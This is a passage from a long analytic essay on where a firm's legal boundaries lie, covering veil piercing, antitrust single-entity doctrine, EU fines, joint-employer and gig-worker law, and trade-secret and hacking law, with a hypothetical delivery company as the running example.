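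The difference between $9 billion and $5.5 billion doesn't show that the victims would have done better in bankruptcy, because the claims had changed in the meantime. A week before the offer, a federal judge had told the plaintiffs to show why their claims should survive, after their witnesses failed to link the powder directly to cancer.

In these rulings, the judges defeated Johnson & Johnson's plan by refusing to let a new company use bankruptcy to settle the whole group's problem. They never held that LTL or Red River was the same firm as its parent, so none of the rulings set the separate companies aside.

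### What would settle it

Counting more reported decisions is unlikely to show whether courts follow control or protect separate pools of assets, because the two issues usually arise in the same cases. An owner who treats a company's bank account as his own also controls the company. The useful cases are ones where an owner completely controls several companies, keeps honest and separate books, misleads nobody, and leaves one of the companies unable to pay a stranger. *Walkovszky* comes close to this, and Carlton kept his limited liability, at least on the facts first alleged.

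Researchers could look for more such cases in complaints instead of opinions, since a complaint exists even when the parties settle. One legal database holds more than 2,000 complaints from 2000 to 2005 in which plaintiffs may have asked a court to pierce the veil. Tracing how these cases ended, including what the victims received, would show whether control alone is ever enough. The register is a poor guide to where a firm ends if control alone is often enough. If that almost never happens, the legal line is real but conditional, and outsiders, including an AI, have good reason to treat Northline Vans Ltd as separate from Northline Inc. as long as Northline's own managers do.

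## When competition law counts several companies as one

A court considering whether to pierce the veil starts with the registered company and asks whether to look past it. Competition law must first decide what counts as a firm, because it forbids separate firms to fix prices or share out customers, and an illegal agreement requires at least two firms. If Northline Inc. tells Northline Vans Ltd what to charge for a parcel, two legal persons have settled on a price. But treating that as a cartel would make it illegal to manage almost any group of companies.

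### One driver and several horses

The American rule comes from a dispute about steel tubing. Regal Tube was an unincorporated division of a larger company until Copperweld bought it in 1972 and moved its assets into a new, wholly owned subsidiary. David Grohne, who had once run Regal, then founded a rival called Independence Tube and ordered a tubing mill from a supplier. After Copperweld sent the supplier a warning letter, the supplier pulled out, and Independence started production nine months late. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired, and awarded about $2.5 million, which the judge tripled under antitrust law. But the jury cleared the supplier, so the only conspirators were a parent and its subsidiary.

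In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to three that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against anticompetitive agreements. The ruling reversed an appeals court, which had found the two companies separate enough to uphold the jury's verdict. The jurors had considered, among other things, whether the companies had separate managers, clients, bank accounts and offices. The Supreme Court majority compared the companies to a team of horses with one driver. It didn't matter how loosely the parent controlled the subsidiary, because it could take full control whenever it liked. Grossman and Hart similarly define ownership as the right to decide, whether or not the owner regularly uses it.

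The majority reasoned from the purpose of the ban. When rivals agree on a price, the market loses independent decision-makers. It loses none when a parent instructs its subsidiary, because the two were already a single decision-maker. Regal was no more dangerous to competition as a subsidiary than it had been as a division, and a rule that treated the two differently would mostly lead companies to reorganize on paper. For example, after the Court held two Seagram subsidiaries liable in 1951 for jointly refusing to supply a wholesaler, Seagram turned its subsidiaries into divisions.

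The majority admitted that this leaves a gap. A single large firm can restrain trade as badly as two smaller ones acting together, but the Sherman Act doesn't prohibit this unless the firm threatens to monopolize a market. Copperweld's letter did Independence the same damage whether it came from one firm or two. The majority accepted the gap because judges would probably discourage competition too if they reviewed every aggressive move by a single firm.

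*Partial Ownership of Subsidiaries, Unity of Purpose, and Antitrust Liability*, a law student's comment from about 2002, found that the rule is clear only when the parent owns all of the subsidiary. In *Copperweld*, the Court declined to say when a parent can conspire with a company it partly owns, but it did discuss an older case in which the American company Timken owned 30 percent of one foreign company and 50 percent of another. Timken apparently couldn't control either without the agreement of a man named Dewar, who owned 24 percent of the first and 50 percent of the second. It makes sense to treat companies like these as separate from Timken.

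General Motors and Fisher Body are harder to classify. GM owned a majority of Fisher from 1919, but until 1924 the voting trust kept it from taking control at will. Fisher's other shareholders also had separate interests. Under the reasoning in *Copperweld*, the two were probably still separate firms in those years.

### Football teams that sell caps together

The Supreme Court faced the reverse situation in *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), where several firms acted through a single company. Each team in the National Football League (NFL) managed its own logos and trademarks until 1963, when the teams formed a joint company to license them. American Needle, a cap maker, sued after it lost its license. *American Needle Ten Years Later* (Lindsay, 2019) explains that the question was still whether the agreement joined "independent centers of decisionmaking".

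The Court decided unanimously that the NFL teams were capable of conspiring when they licensed jointly. According to *Supreme Court Holds in NFL Case That Whether Members of a Group* (2010), it did so because the teams compete for fans, ticket sales, clothing sales and players as well as on the field. The ruling did not make joint licensing illegal, but it meant a court had to examine what the teams had agreed.

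A joint venture may still count as one firm for some of its decisions, though Pillsbury's *In American Needle v. NFL, Supreme Court Holds That NFL Joint* calls the extent of this protection unclear and perhaps narrow. The US government had suggested counting teams as one firm where they had "effectively merged" part of their operations and the disputed restraint did not significantly affect competition outside that part. The Court found it unnecessary to adopt this test.

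*American Needle* is awkward for anyone who hopes to locate a firm's boundary by looking for a group agent. A cartel that meets every month, keeps minutes, sticks to its earlier decisions and punishes members who cheat could be an agent in Pettit's sense. If that were enough to make it one firm, the best-organized cartels would be legal. Courts applying competition law avoid this result by asking who would be competing without the agreement.

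### The European undertaking

European Union competition law applies to "undertakings". An undertaking is any entity engaged in economic activity, regardless of its legal status or how it is financed. A single undertaking may consist of several people or companies.

In *Viho* (Case C-73/95 P, 1996), the European Court of Justice considered the pen maker Parker, which owned all the shares in its subsidiaries in five countries. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *Doctrine of the Single Economic Entity*, a team that Parker appointed controlled the subsidiaries' sales targets, margins, costs and stocks, chose their product range, and issued instructions about prices and discounts. The Court held that Parker and its subsidiaries were one economic unit, so the ban on agreements between undertakings did not apply to them, though the separate rule against abusing a dominant position still might.

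So far this matches *Copperweld*. But in Europe, companies that count as one firm also share liability. In one case, several producers of choline chloride, a vitamin used in animal feed, fixed prices and divided up markets. Companies wholly owned by Akzo Nobel took part, but the Dutch parent company itself did not. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined the parent and four subsidiaries €20.99 million and made each of them liable for the whole sum.

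In *Akzo Nobel & Ors v Commission* (2009), the European Court of Justice upheld a parent company's liability for its subsidiaries' conduct. If a parent owns all the shares in a subsidiary, the Commission may presume that the parent exercises "decisive influence" over it unless the parent proves otherwise. The Commission had argued that putting the burden of proof on the parent was fair because only people inside the group know how it is run.

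Akzo Nobel wanted the inquiry limited to commercial policy in a narrow sense, such as pricing and distribution. The Court replied that a subsidiary's conduct on the market was only one sign of an economic unit, and that all its economic, organizational and legal links with the parent were relevant. That makes the presumption hard to rebut, since few parents leave a wholly owned company alone in every respect. A parent that did could in principle rebut it, whereas under *Copperweld* a wholly owned subsidiary's independence makes no difference.

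Akzo Nobel's group created one of the four subsidiaries in June 1999, eight months after the cartel ended. That subsidiary took over most of the choline chloride business, and the Commission fined it as the successor to that business. Northline could not count on avoiding a fine like this by moving its vans into a new company.

### Fines that follow the group

The Commission's fine may not exceed 10 percent of the undertaking's total turnover in the previous business year. Akzo Nobel's group had a turnover of €13 billion in 2003, so the ceiling was €1.3 billion. The fine was €20.99 million, about 0.16 percent of turnover. The companies objected that this was more than 10 percent of the newest subsidiary's own turnover, which implies that the subsidiary sold less than €210 million a year, but the lower court rejected their argument.

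This removes one reason to divide a business. Suppose a group with a turnover of €200 million splits into 20 equal companies, and one of them joins a cartel. The highest possible fine would be €1 million if that company counted alone, but it is €20 million, the same as before the split, if the group counts as one undertaking.

The concept has since spread to data protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also sets maximum fines by turnover, and its preamble says that "undertaking" means the same as in competition law. The European Court of Justice's *ILVA A/S* (2025) concerned a Danish furniture chain that had kept data on at least 350,000 former customers for too long. Prosecutors asked for a fine of 1.5 million kroner (about €201,000), based partly on the turnover of ILVA's whole group. The trial court considered only ILVA, the one company on trial, and fined it 100,000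 kroner.

For this kind of breach the maximum is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The turnover figures in the judgment give these ceilings:

| | ILVA alone | Whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Annual turnover | €241 million | €881 million |
| 4 percent of turnover | €9.6 million | €35.2 million |
| Highest possible fine | €20 million | €35.2 million |

The Court ruled that the undertaking's turnover determines the ceiling, but that the concept of an undertaking does not affect whether a company deserves a fine at all. It added that a fine has to reflect what the recipient can really afford if it is to deter anyone, and that judges should consider the undertaking when they assess this. In September 2025 the Danish High Court raised the fine to 1.5 million kroner (Littler, *The Danish High Court increases GDPR fine to DKK 1.5 million*, 2025). The higher ceiling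 can't explain the increase, since the new fine was about a hundredth of what the law allowed even for ILVA alone. The Court's point about what the recipient can afford is a likelier explanation. Pingen (2025), in *ECJ*, suggests that the Court's ruling could set a precedent for fines under other EU laws, including the AI Act.

### Who can sue, and where

A Spanish company called Sumal bought two trucks between 1997 and 1999 from a Spanish subsidiary of Daimler, the German maker of Mercedes-Benz trucks. The Commission later found that Daimler had colluded on prices with fourteen other truck makers. Sumal claimed €22,204.35 from the subsidiary, but a Barcelona court rejected the claim because the Commission's decision didn't name the subsidiary.

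The European Court of Justice's *Judgment in Case C-882/19 Sumal* (2021) allows a cartel victim to sue a subsidiary for its parent's infringement. The victim must prove that the two companies have close economic, organizational and legal links, and that the subsidiary's business has a specific link to the infringement, which normally means that it sold the products the cartel covered. The subsidiary may deny that it belongs to the same undertaking as its parent, but it can't dispute an infringement that the Commission has already found.

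Control explains why a parent should answer for its subsidiary, but it can't explain *Sumal*, because a Spanish truck dealer does not control Daimler. The Court even ruled out national laws that make one company liable for another only when it controls the other. Bird & Bird's *The Sumal-judgement* notes that one parent may now belong to several economic units, depending on the activity in question. Lawyers had generally assumed that a company belonged to only one. This is hard to reconcile with fines based on the turnover of a whole group, some of whose companies may have nothing to do with the infringement. The *ILVA* judgment does not discuss the problem.

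MOL, a Hungarian oil company, relied on group unity to sue over the same cartel. Its subsidiaries in five countries had bought or leased 71 trucks from Mercedes-Benz. Under EU rules, someone who suffers a wrong can usually sue either where the defendant is based or where the harm occurred. MOL sued in Budapest, arguing that the group's losses ended up at its headquarters there. It said that a group treated as one unit when it breaks the law must also be treated as one when someone else's breach harms it.

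The European Court of Justice rejected this in *MOL Magyar Olaj- és Gázipari Nyrt. v Mercedes-Benz Group AG* (2024). The subsidiaries had paid the inflated prices, so the harm occurred in the markets where they bought the trucks. A cartel member can expect lawsuits there, but it can't easily predict where each customer's parent has its headquarters. The judgment decides only which courts can hear the case, not whether a parent can ever recover its subsidiaries' losses.

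The Court has also refused to let a claimant serve legal papers on a parent company at its subsidiary's address, even if the two form one economic unit. Linklaters' *CJEU confirms that the “single economic unit” doctrine does not apply* treats this case and MOL's as signs that the doctrine does not extend to procedure.

A 2025 case about Heineken and its Greek subsidiary, Athenian Brewery, shows that this is too simple. *One Undertaking, Multiple Entities*, a study on the Swedish competition authority's website, says the case extended the doctrine to questions of jurisdiction. A claimant suing a parent and its subsidiary together in the parent's home court can rely on the presumption of decisive influence to get the case started. In these cases, group unity helped decide where a claimant could sue the group, but not where the group could sue others. The study also notes that liability for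 joint ventures and minority shareholdings can depend on who actually has control.

### Is there one true boundary?

European law can therefore treat one group as a single actor when it breaks competition law and as several when it claims damages. Similarly, in American law, CPC International and its wholly owned chemical subsidiary could not have conspired with each other under *Copperweld*, but the parent did not automatically owe the subsidiary's cleanup costs under *Bestfoods*. These results look inconsistent if a firm has one true boundary, whether that boundary lies around a group agent or around the assets an owner controls.

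Defenders of a single boundary can reasonably reply that a 17-year-old is one person even though the law may try her for theft but not let her vote. In the same way, MOL and its subsidiaries could be one firm that had to sue somewhere less convenient. An individual who suffers harm in Austria can't normally sue in Budapest either just because she feels the financial loss there. *Copperweld* and *Bestfoods* don't conflict, because people can agree on what a firm is and still disagree about who should pay for its pollution.

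This reply works less well for *Sumal*, where the unit changes with the products. Suppose Northline operates in the EU and Northline Inc. also owns a chain of cafés, which it controls as tightly as the vans. Grossman and Hart would call all of it one firm, and Pettit would probably find one agent. If Northline Inc. fixed parcel prices with a rival, an overcharged customer could sue Northline Vans Ltd but not the café company. If it fixed coffee prices instead, the reverse would be true. A defender can say that both subsidiaries always belong to the firm and that only one of them is liable for each infringement. That is coherent, but then we need to know what the rule is for, as well as where the firm ends, to tell whom the customer can sue.

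An AI that sets prices for Northline can coordinate Northline Inc. and Northline Vans Ltd without creating a cartel, because the two were never going to compete. That doesn't entitle it to pay one company's bills from the other's account, because they still have separate creditors. If a separately owned rival also hired the AI to set its prices, the AI could replace two independent decisions with one, even if the two firms never spoke to each other and kept their accounts separate.

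## Franchises, platforms and disputed employers

Competition law can treat Northline Inc. and Northline Vans Ltd as one firm because one owns the other. Northline owns no part of its franchised depot, but the depot's drivers wear Northline's uniform, work to its delivery times, and may lose their jobs if it withdraws the franchise. If the depot's owner underpays them, a court has to decide under employment law whether they can also claim from Northline. For the contract drivers who work for Northline directly, a court first has to decide whether they are anyone's employees.

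### Keeping the standards, shedding the staff

David Weil, an American economist who later ran the Labor Department's wage enforcement, calls workplaces like this "fissured". In *Why Fissure?*, Weil (2014) compares a large modern company to a small solar system, with a lead firm at the center and smaller employers orbiting it, some with moons of their own. Profit margins shrink with distance from the center, and the workers feel the effects.

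Weil gives two reasons for the change. First, investors pressed companies to concentrate on what they did best and buy in the rest, starting with tasks such as payroll and cleaning. A hotel company could decide that its main skill was giving business travelers a consistent stay, and leave other companies to own the building and clean the rooms. Second, new technology made it cheaper to check whether contractors were meeting detailed standards. Coase would have expected firms to shrink as markets became cheaper to use, but in his theory a firm that buys a service stops directing the work. Weil's lead firms still specify the work closely.

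Lead firms have good reason to monitor their contractors, since a contractor has its own profit to think about and may cut corners where the lead firm can't see. Weil cites a study of a car-parts company whose quality problems became acute once agency temps made up more than a quarter of its workforce. Plant managers wanted fewer temps, but senior executives kept them because they were cheaper. According to a review of Weil's book in Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss each other's work, computer monitoring lets a lead company protect its brand without bearing some of the labor costs of a large workforce.

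The economists Deborah Goldschmidt and Johannes Schmieder measured how outsourcing affects workers' pay in *The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing and the Evolution of the German Wage Structure* (2017). They searched German social-security records for groups of workers who left an employer together and reappeared at a contractor selling cleaning, security, food or logistics services. Most of these workers were probably doing the same work as before, but their wages fell by about 10 to 15 percent compared with those of similar workers whose jobs stayed in-house.

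This is fairly strong evidence because it follows the same jobs over time, although companies chose which jobs to outsource. The workers seem to lose the extra pay that some employers give all their staff, including cleaners. The evidence suggests that the legal boundary matters, since the cleaners' pay changed when their work hardly did. It doesn't show that the cleaners still belonged to the old firm.

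### Inside a franchise contract

A franchise divides control from employment in writing. Northline's agreement with the depot's owner might contain these clauses:

| Clause | What Northline can do | What it leaves to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Brand | Require its name, uniform and van colors | Paying for them |
| Operations manual | Set delivery times and handling rules, and change them later | Choosing who does the work |
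| Software | Route every parcel and track every van | Dealing with breakdowns and absences |
| Inspection | Visit without notice and score the depot | Fixing whatever fails |
| Royalty | Take 8 percent of sales | Keeping any profit |
| Staff | Nothing, on paper | Hiring, pay, shifts and dismissal |
| Termination | End the franchise after repeated failures | Closing, or starting again under another name |

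In Grossman and Hart's theory, the power to rewrite the manual matters most, because it gives Northline many of the decisions that the contract doesn't settle. The drivers are affected most by the royalty, which depends on sales rather than profit. Suppose the depot sells $500,000 of deliveries a year, pays Northline a $40,000 royalty, and spends $300,000 on wages and $130,000 on everything else. The owner keeps $30,000. If she cuts wages by 10 percent and sales hold up, she doubles her profit, while Northline still gets $40,000. She therefore has a strong reason to underpay, and Northline has little reason to stop her unless service suffers.

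Some franchise contracts do affect staff directly. The economists Alan Krueger and Orley Ashenfelter examined the contracts of 156 large American chains and found that 58 percent restricted franchisees from hiring workers employed elsewhere in the chain. If a chain's outlets are separate firms, such a clause is an agreement not to compete for workers, which can break competition law. But it is harder for the franchisor to deny that it employs the staff if the outlets are one firm.

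### The American joint-employer test

American law can treat two companies as joint employers of the same person. Under union law, both may then have to bargain with the workers' union. Under wage law, both can owe unpaid wages.

The modern dispute began at a recycling plant in Milpitas, California. Browning-Ferris owned the plant, and a staffing agency called Leadpoint employed most of the people who sorted the waste. Browning-Ferris controlled the speed of the conveyor belts, could reject any worker Leadpoint sent, and barred Leadpoint from paying its workers more than Browning-Ferris paid its own employees for similar work. In 2015 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which administers American union law, ruled 3–2 that the companies were joint employers. The board held that control could count even if Browning-Ferris exercised it through Leadpoint, or had a contractual right to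 it but never used it.

In 2018 a federal appeals court agreed that indirect and reserved control were relevant, but faulted the board for not separating control over the workers' conditions from the ordinary control any customer has over a contractor. The distinction matters because a homeowner who tells a roofing company to finish by Friday also affects the roofers' hours.

The board's 2020 rule was much narrower. It requires "substantial direct and immediate" control over essential terms of employment, which Ogletree Deakins (2026), a law firm for employers, lists as wages, benefits, hours, hiring, discharge, discipline, supervision and direction. In 2023 the board tried to replace it with a rule that required only indirect or reserved control, according to McDermott's *Department of Labor proposes new joint-employer standard*. A federal court in Texas struck down the 2023 rule on March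 8, 2024, before it took effect. The judge thought it would make almost anyone who hired a contractor a joint employer, since almost every such contract affects some condition of the work.

In February 2026 the board formally restored the 2020 rule to the regulations. Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Formalizes Return of First Trump Joint Employer Rule* (2026) notes that this changed nothing in practice, because the 2023 rule had never applied. The 2020 rule may not last either. *NLRB Withdraws 2023 Joint Employer Rule, Reinstates 2020 Standard in "Ministerial" Action* (James and Blakely, 2026) reported in March that a large service workers' union was challenging it in a federal appeals court.

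The Labor Department, which enforces wage law, is preparing its own test for whether a company counts as a worker's employer. The proposal it announced in April (Department of Labor, 2026) has four main factors: whether the company hires or fires the worker, substantially controls the worker's schedule or conditions, sets the pay, and keeps the employment records. If all four point the same way, they very probably settle the question. Control that the company only reserves counts for less than control it actually uses, and franchising and brand standards don't count.

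Under this test Northline would probably not be a joint employer of the depot's drivers, since the owner hires and pays them and keeps their files. The best argument that it is one is the routing software. Giving each driver the next address comes close to supervising them directly, whereas a manual with the instruction "deliver by noon" leaves the owner to decide whom to send.

Comments on the proposal closed on June 22, and the department does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Ogletree Deakins points out that the rule would guide only the department's own enforcement, and courts would keep their own tests. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that is close to the unions and opposes the proposal, estimates in Gruenberg (2026), *New Trump rule to cost workers $3.7 billion yearly*, that the rule could cost at least 595,000 workers $3.7 billion a year. That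 is an average of over $6,000 each, a very large loss for low-paid workers.

The Department of Labor's *Final Rule* (2026), announced on November 19, addresses the separate question of who counts as an employee. The test is whether workers are in business for themselves or depend economically on someone else for work. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) gives the effective date as January 22, 2027. The central factors in the department's earlier proposal were who controls the work and whether the worker can make a profit or loss through their own initiative. Northline's contract drivers will probably have a harder time claiming to be employees if they choose their own hours and can earn more by managing their costs well.

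### Drivers on an app

Uber told a British tribunal that it was a booking agent for thousands of small businesses, each consisting of one driver. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in *Uber v Aslam* (2021) and held that the drivers were "workers", a British category between employee and self-employed that carries rights to the minimum wage and paid holiday.

The court relied mainly on five facts. Uber set the fares. It wrote the contract, and drivers could not negotiate the terms. It tracked how many trips drivers declined or cancelled and could log them off for too many. It used passengers' ratings to manage how drivers worked. And it kept drivers and passengers from dealing with each other beyond a single ride, so drivers couldn't build up their own customers. The judges refused to start from the written contract, because the law exists to protect people who can't bargain over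 one.

California puts less weight on control. Under the "ABC test", which its Supreme Court adopted in 2018 and its legislature extended from 2020, a worker is an employee unless the company proves all of the following:

- **A.** The worker is free from its control.
- **B.** The work is outside the company's usual business.
- **C.** The worker has an independent trade of the same kind.

Northline could give its contract drivers complete freedom and still fail part B, because delivering parcels is its business. But a test this strict also classifies some people who want to be freelancers as employees, and California soon exempted many occupations.

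Voters exempted app drivers too when they passed Proposition 22 in November 2020, after Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on it. The state's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024. The measure treats drivers as contractors if the company doesn't fix their hours, make them accept particular trips, or stop them from working for rivals. Drivers get some benefits in return, including a guarantee of 120 percent of the minimum wage for time spent on trips, plus an allowance per mile. If the minimum wage is $15 and a driver is logged in for ten hours but on trips for six, the guarantee is 6 × $18 = $108, before mileage. If waiting time counted, as it did in *Uber v Aslam* for drivers who were logged in and ready to accept trips, the minimum would be 10 × $15 = $150.

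European Union governments adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024. Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) explains that when the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes employment unless the platform proves otherwise. This helps drivers because the platform holds most of the evidence. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that workers must be able to learn about the automated systems that manage them, have a human review significant decisions, and contest those decisions.

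Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Haász (2026) reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only four of the 27 met the deadline, namely Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. For most of them, it is too early to know what the presumption will change.

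### Is the driver part of the firm?

Coase would look at whether a company gives a worker orders. An app driver who can stay at home gets fewer orders than a mechanic on a shift, but the difference narrows once the driver logs in. Under the contract view, a firm has no boundary and only what each side agreed to matters, so this view is a poor guide when one side wrote every term.

Grossman and Hart's theory gives different answers depending on which asset we consider. Drivers own their cars, which puts them outside Uber, but Uber controls the app, and a driver excluded from it gets no Uber passengers. The UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly. It accepted that drivers had more control over their equipment than most employees do, but noted that Uber owned the technology and used it to control them. Similarly, the franchised depot's owner has the building and the vans, while Northline has the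 name and the software that bring in the parcels.

If a firm is a pool of assets, the driver and the depot are clearly separate from the company whose name they use, because each has its own creditors. If a firm is a group agent, an app driver, like Northline's drivers, is barely part of it, even if he is its employee. The depot's owner can form her own plans, at least about staff. On the open-system account, the driver would probably be inside the firm, because the app controls which customers reach him, and the depot would probably be partly outside if it also finds its own customers.

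Some observations could show how much control there is, though none can tell us which of these is the right meaning of "firm". A platform's records could show whether drivers who decline a fifth of their trips later get the same offers and pay as drivers who decline none. If they do, their freedom to refuse is real. For franchises, researchers could study chains that run some outlets themselves and franchise others, and check whether the franchised outlets change their shifts as much as the chain's own outlets when the chain shortens its delivery times. If they do, the franchise owner has very little control over staffing, even if her contract leaves it to her. The contract alone can't show this, and neither can a single lawsuit, because each side picks its examples.

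### Control that goes into hiding

A test based on control also gives companies a reason to give up some control, including control that may have protected workers. Suppose Northline spends $10,000 a year on safety training for the depot's drivers. The training saves Northline $15,000 by preventing delays and bad publicity, and it prevents injuries that would cost the drivers $40,000. If offering the training adds $8,000 to Northline's expected liability as a possible employer, Northline is $3,000 better off without it, and the drivers bear the injuries.

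The Labor Department proposes to prevent this by disregarding safety rules, anti-harassment policies and sample handbooks. That seems sensible, but it would also disregard quality standards, which lets a company disguise control as a quality standard. If Northline requires the depot to send out every parcel within two hours of its arrival, it largely determines how many people must work the morning shift without mentioning staff. An AI system that manages drivers could leave even less evidence of control. It might learn which bonuses, and how long a wait after a refusal, will get each driver to accept a trip, and so get drivers to comply without giving them orders.

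Companies can also keep control over workers while another company employs them. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) discusses subcontracting in German food delivery, where a platform's couriers may work for another company. A presumption of employment does little for a courier who already works for a small subcontractor that can't pay. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, suggested requiring platforms to employ their couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher think a ban on subcontracted labor would be very helpful.

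A less drastic rule would make the lead company guarantee the legal minimum wage for work done under its brand, whether or not it controls the workers. Northline would then gain nothing by hiding its control or canceling the training, and it would have reason to choose franchisees who pay properly. But it would sometimes have to pay for the misconduct of an owner it could not practically supervise, and it might respond by refusing to franchise to anyone without substantial savings. These drawbacks seem acceptable for unpaid minimum wages, which are fairly easy to calculate and insure against. Making Northline bargain with a union over shifts that the depot's owner actually sets herself is harder to justify.

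## What counts as intruding on a firm

The law limits what outsiders may do to Northline. Suppose a rival asks an AI to find out how Northline delivers so cheaply. The AI could post 200 parcels with trackers inside and work out the routes from their movements. It could fly a drone over the depot at loading time, or log in to the dispatch software with a mechanic's password. All three methods might reveal the same route plan. In the United States, posting the trackers is generally lawful, using the mechanic's password is generally a crime, and flying the drone is harder to judge.

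### Working out a secret

The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for criminal cases, defines a trade secret as information that is neither generally known nor easy to discover by proper means, that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect, and that has economic value because it is secret.

The owner of a trade secret can't stop everyone from learning it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in federal court over secrets acquired by "improper means". The U.S. Code (2021) defines the term to cover theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and getting someone to break a duty of secrecy. The definition excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp* (1974) describes as working backward from a known product to the process behind it. According to the ABA's *Reverse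 Engineering* (2017), every state's trade secret law permits reverse engineering. The European Union's 2016 directive on trade secrets also lets people study, take apart or test a publicly available product, or one they lawfully possess if they are under no valid duty to refrain.

The tracked parcels are close to reverse engineering, because the rival buys an ordinary delivery and watches what happens to it. Northline might have a contract claim if its terms banned trackers. Otherwise it could sue someone who stole the route plan but not someone who reconstructed it. (A patent is stronger in this respect, since it binds even people who invent the same thing independently.)

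In March 1969 two photographers flew over a methanol plant that duPont was building in Beaumont, Texas, and took sixteen pictures for a client they refused to name. The plant had no roof yet, and duPont said a skilled person could deduce its secret process from the pictures. The photographers replied that they had stayed in public airspace, broken no flight rules, deceived nobody and promised duPont nothing.

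A federal appeals court held in *duPont v. Christopher* (1970) that duPont had a valid claim if its allegations were true. Under the opinion, reproduced in full by WIPO, the UN's intellectual-property agency, a competitor may analyze the finished product or do its own research, but it may not take the process while the owner is making reasonable efforts to hide it. Building a temporary roof to stop what the court called "a school boy's trick" would have cost duPont a great deal. If the roof cost $2 million and the flight $500, a rule that allowed the flight would push duPont to spend $2 million on a roof that did nothing to help it produce methanol.

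This reasoning makes economic sense but gives an AI little to measure. The judges said "improper" depends on time, place and circumstances, and they protected firms from spying they could not reasonably have anticipated or prevented. A hired plane was a surprise in 1969, but drones are now common, so a court might expect Northline to load its vans indoors.

### The regulator's camera

The U.S. Supreme Court considered similar photographs in *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had inspected two power plants at Dow's 2,000-acre chemical complex in Michigan with the company's consent. When Dow refused a second inspection, the EPA hired an aerial photographer instead of getting a warrant. The photographer used a mapping camera to take pictures of the site from 12,000, 3,000 and 1,200 feet. Dow had a guarded fence, alarms and a ban on unauthorized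 cameras, but much of its equipment stood in the open, and the company said covering it would be too expensive.

By five votes to four, the Court held that the flights were not a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, so the agency needed no warrant. Dow argued that trade secret law would have stopped a competitor from taking the same pictures. The majority called this irrelevant because the EPA wanted to regulate Dow, not compete with it. Entering a building would have raised different questions, as would a device that picked up conversations through the walls. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting in part, warned that this approach would let constitutional protection decay as technology advanced.

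Critch's measure of exfiltration explains why analyzing a product differs from photographing a plant. Suppose outsiders think duPont is equally likely to be using any of four catalysts, so their uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the methanol contains traces that identify the catalyst, a chemist who analyzes a sample adds nothing to exfiltration, because the information left in duPont's own shipments. If the methanol is pure and only a photograph reveals the catalyst, exfiltration is 2 bits. It would also be 2 bits if the EPA had hired the plane, so the measure doesn't account for who hired it.

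The law also protects a company's secrets on a different basis from a person's privacy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Rejects Argument that Corporations Have “Personal Privacy” Interests* (2011) describes how a trade association of AT&T's competitors requested government records about an investigation of the company. The Freedom of Information Act lets the government withhold some law-enforcement records to protect "personal privacy". AT&T argued that because the Act defines "person" to include corporations, "personal" must include them too. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), noting that a separate exemption already covered companies' commercial and financial information.

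That seems right if companies can't suffer. AT&T's employees can feel exposed and its shareholders can lose money, and the Act has exemptions for both kinds of harm. AT&T wanted a third kind of protection, for the company's own privacy.

### Gates up and gates down

Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent six mass emails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff over about two years. Intel told him to stop and tried to block him, but he got around the blocks by sending from different computers. Intel sued him for trespass to chattels, or interfering with someone's movable property. In 2003 the California Supreme Court ruled four to three for Hamidi, because his messages had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. The court did not count the time employees spent reading and discussing the emails as an injury to the computers.

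Hacking law has a different test. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a Georgia police sergeant had not violated the Act by looking up a license plate in a police database for money, because he was entitled to use that database. Liability depends on whether a person is entitled to access that part of the system, regardless of their reason. The majority left open whether written rules can limit that access or only technical barriers can.

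The company hiQ used software to copy public LinkedIn profiles, a practice called scraping, and used the data to predict which employees might quit. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reasoned that the hacking law probably didn't apply, because nothing restricts access to a web page open to everyone. But later that year a trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it and an order to stop scraping.

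Contract has limits too, as two 2024 rulings about the data-collection company Bright Data showed. In January a judge found that Meta's terms did not bar Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. In May another judge dismissed a complaint by X, formerly Twitter, because X had not shown that the scraping impaired its servers and could not use contract law to give itself something like a copyright in its users' posts.

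### Shopping with someone else's agent

These cases assumed that a firm could tell who was seeking access. That assumption was the main issue in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's own account. Amazon told Perplexity before the release that its AI products were not authorized to use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to label the assistant in a way that would have let Amazon recognize and block it.

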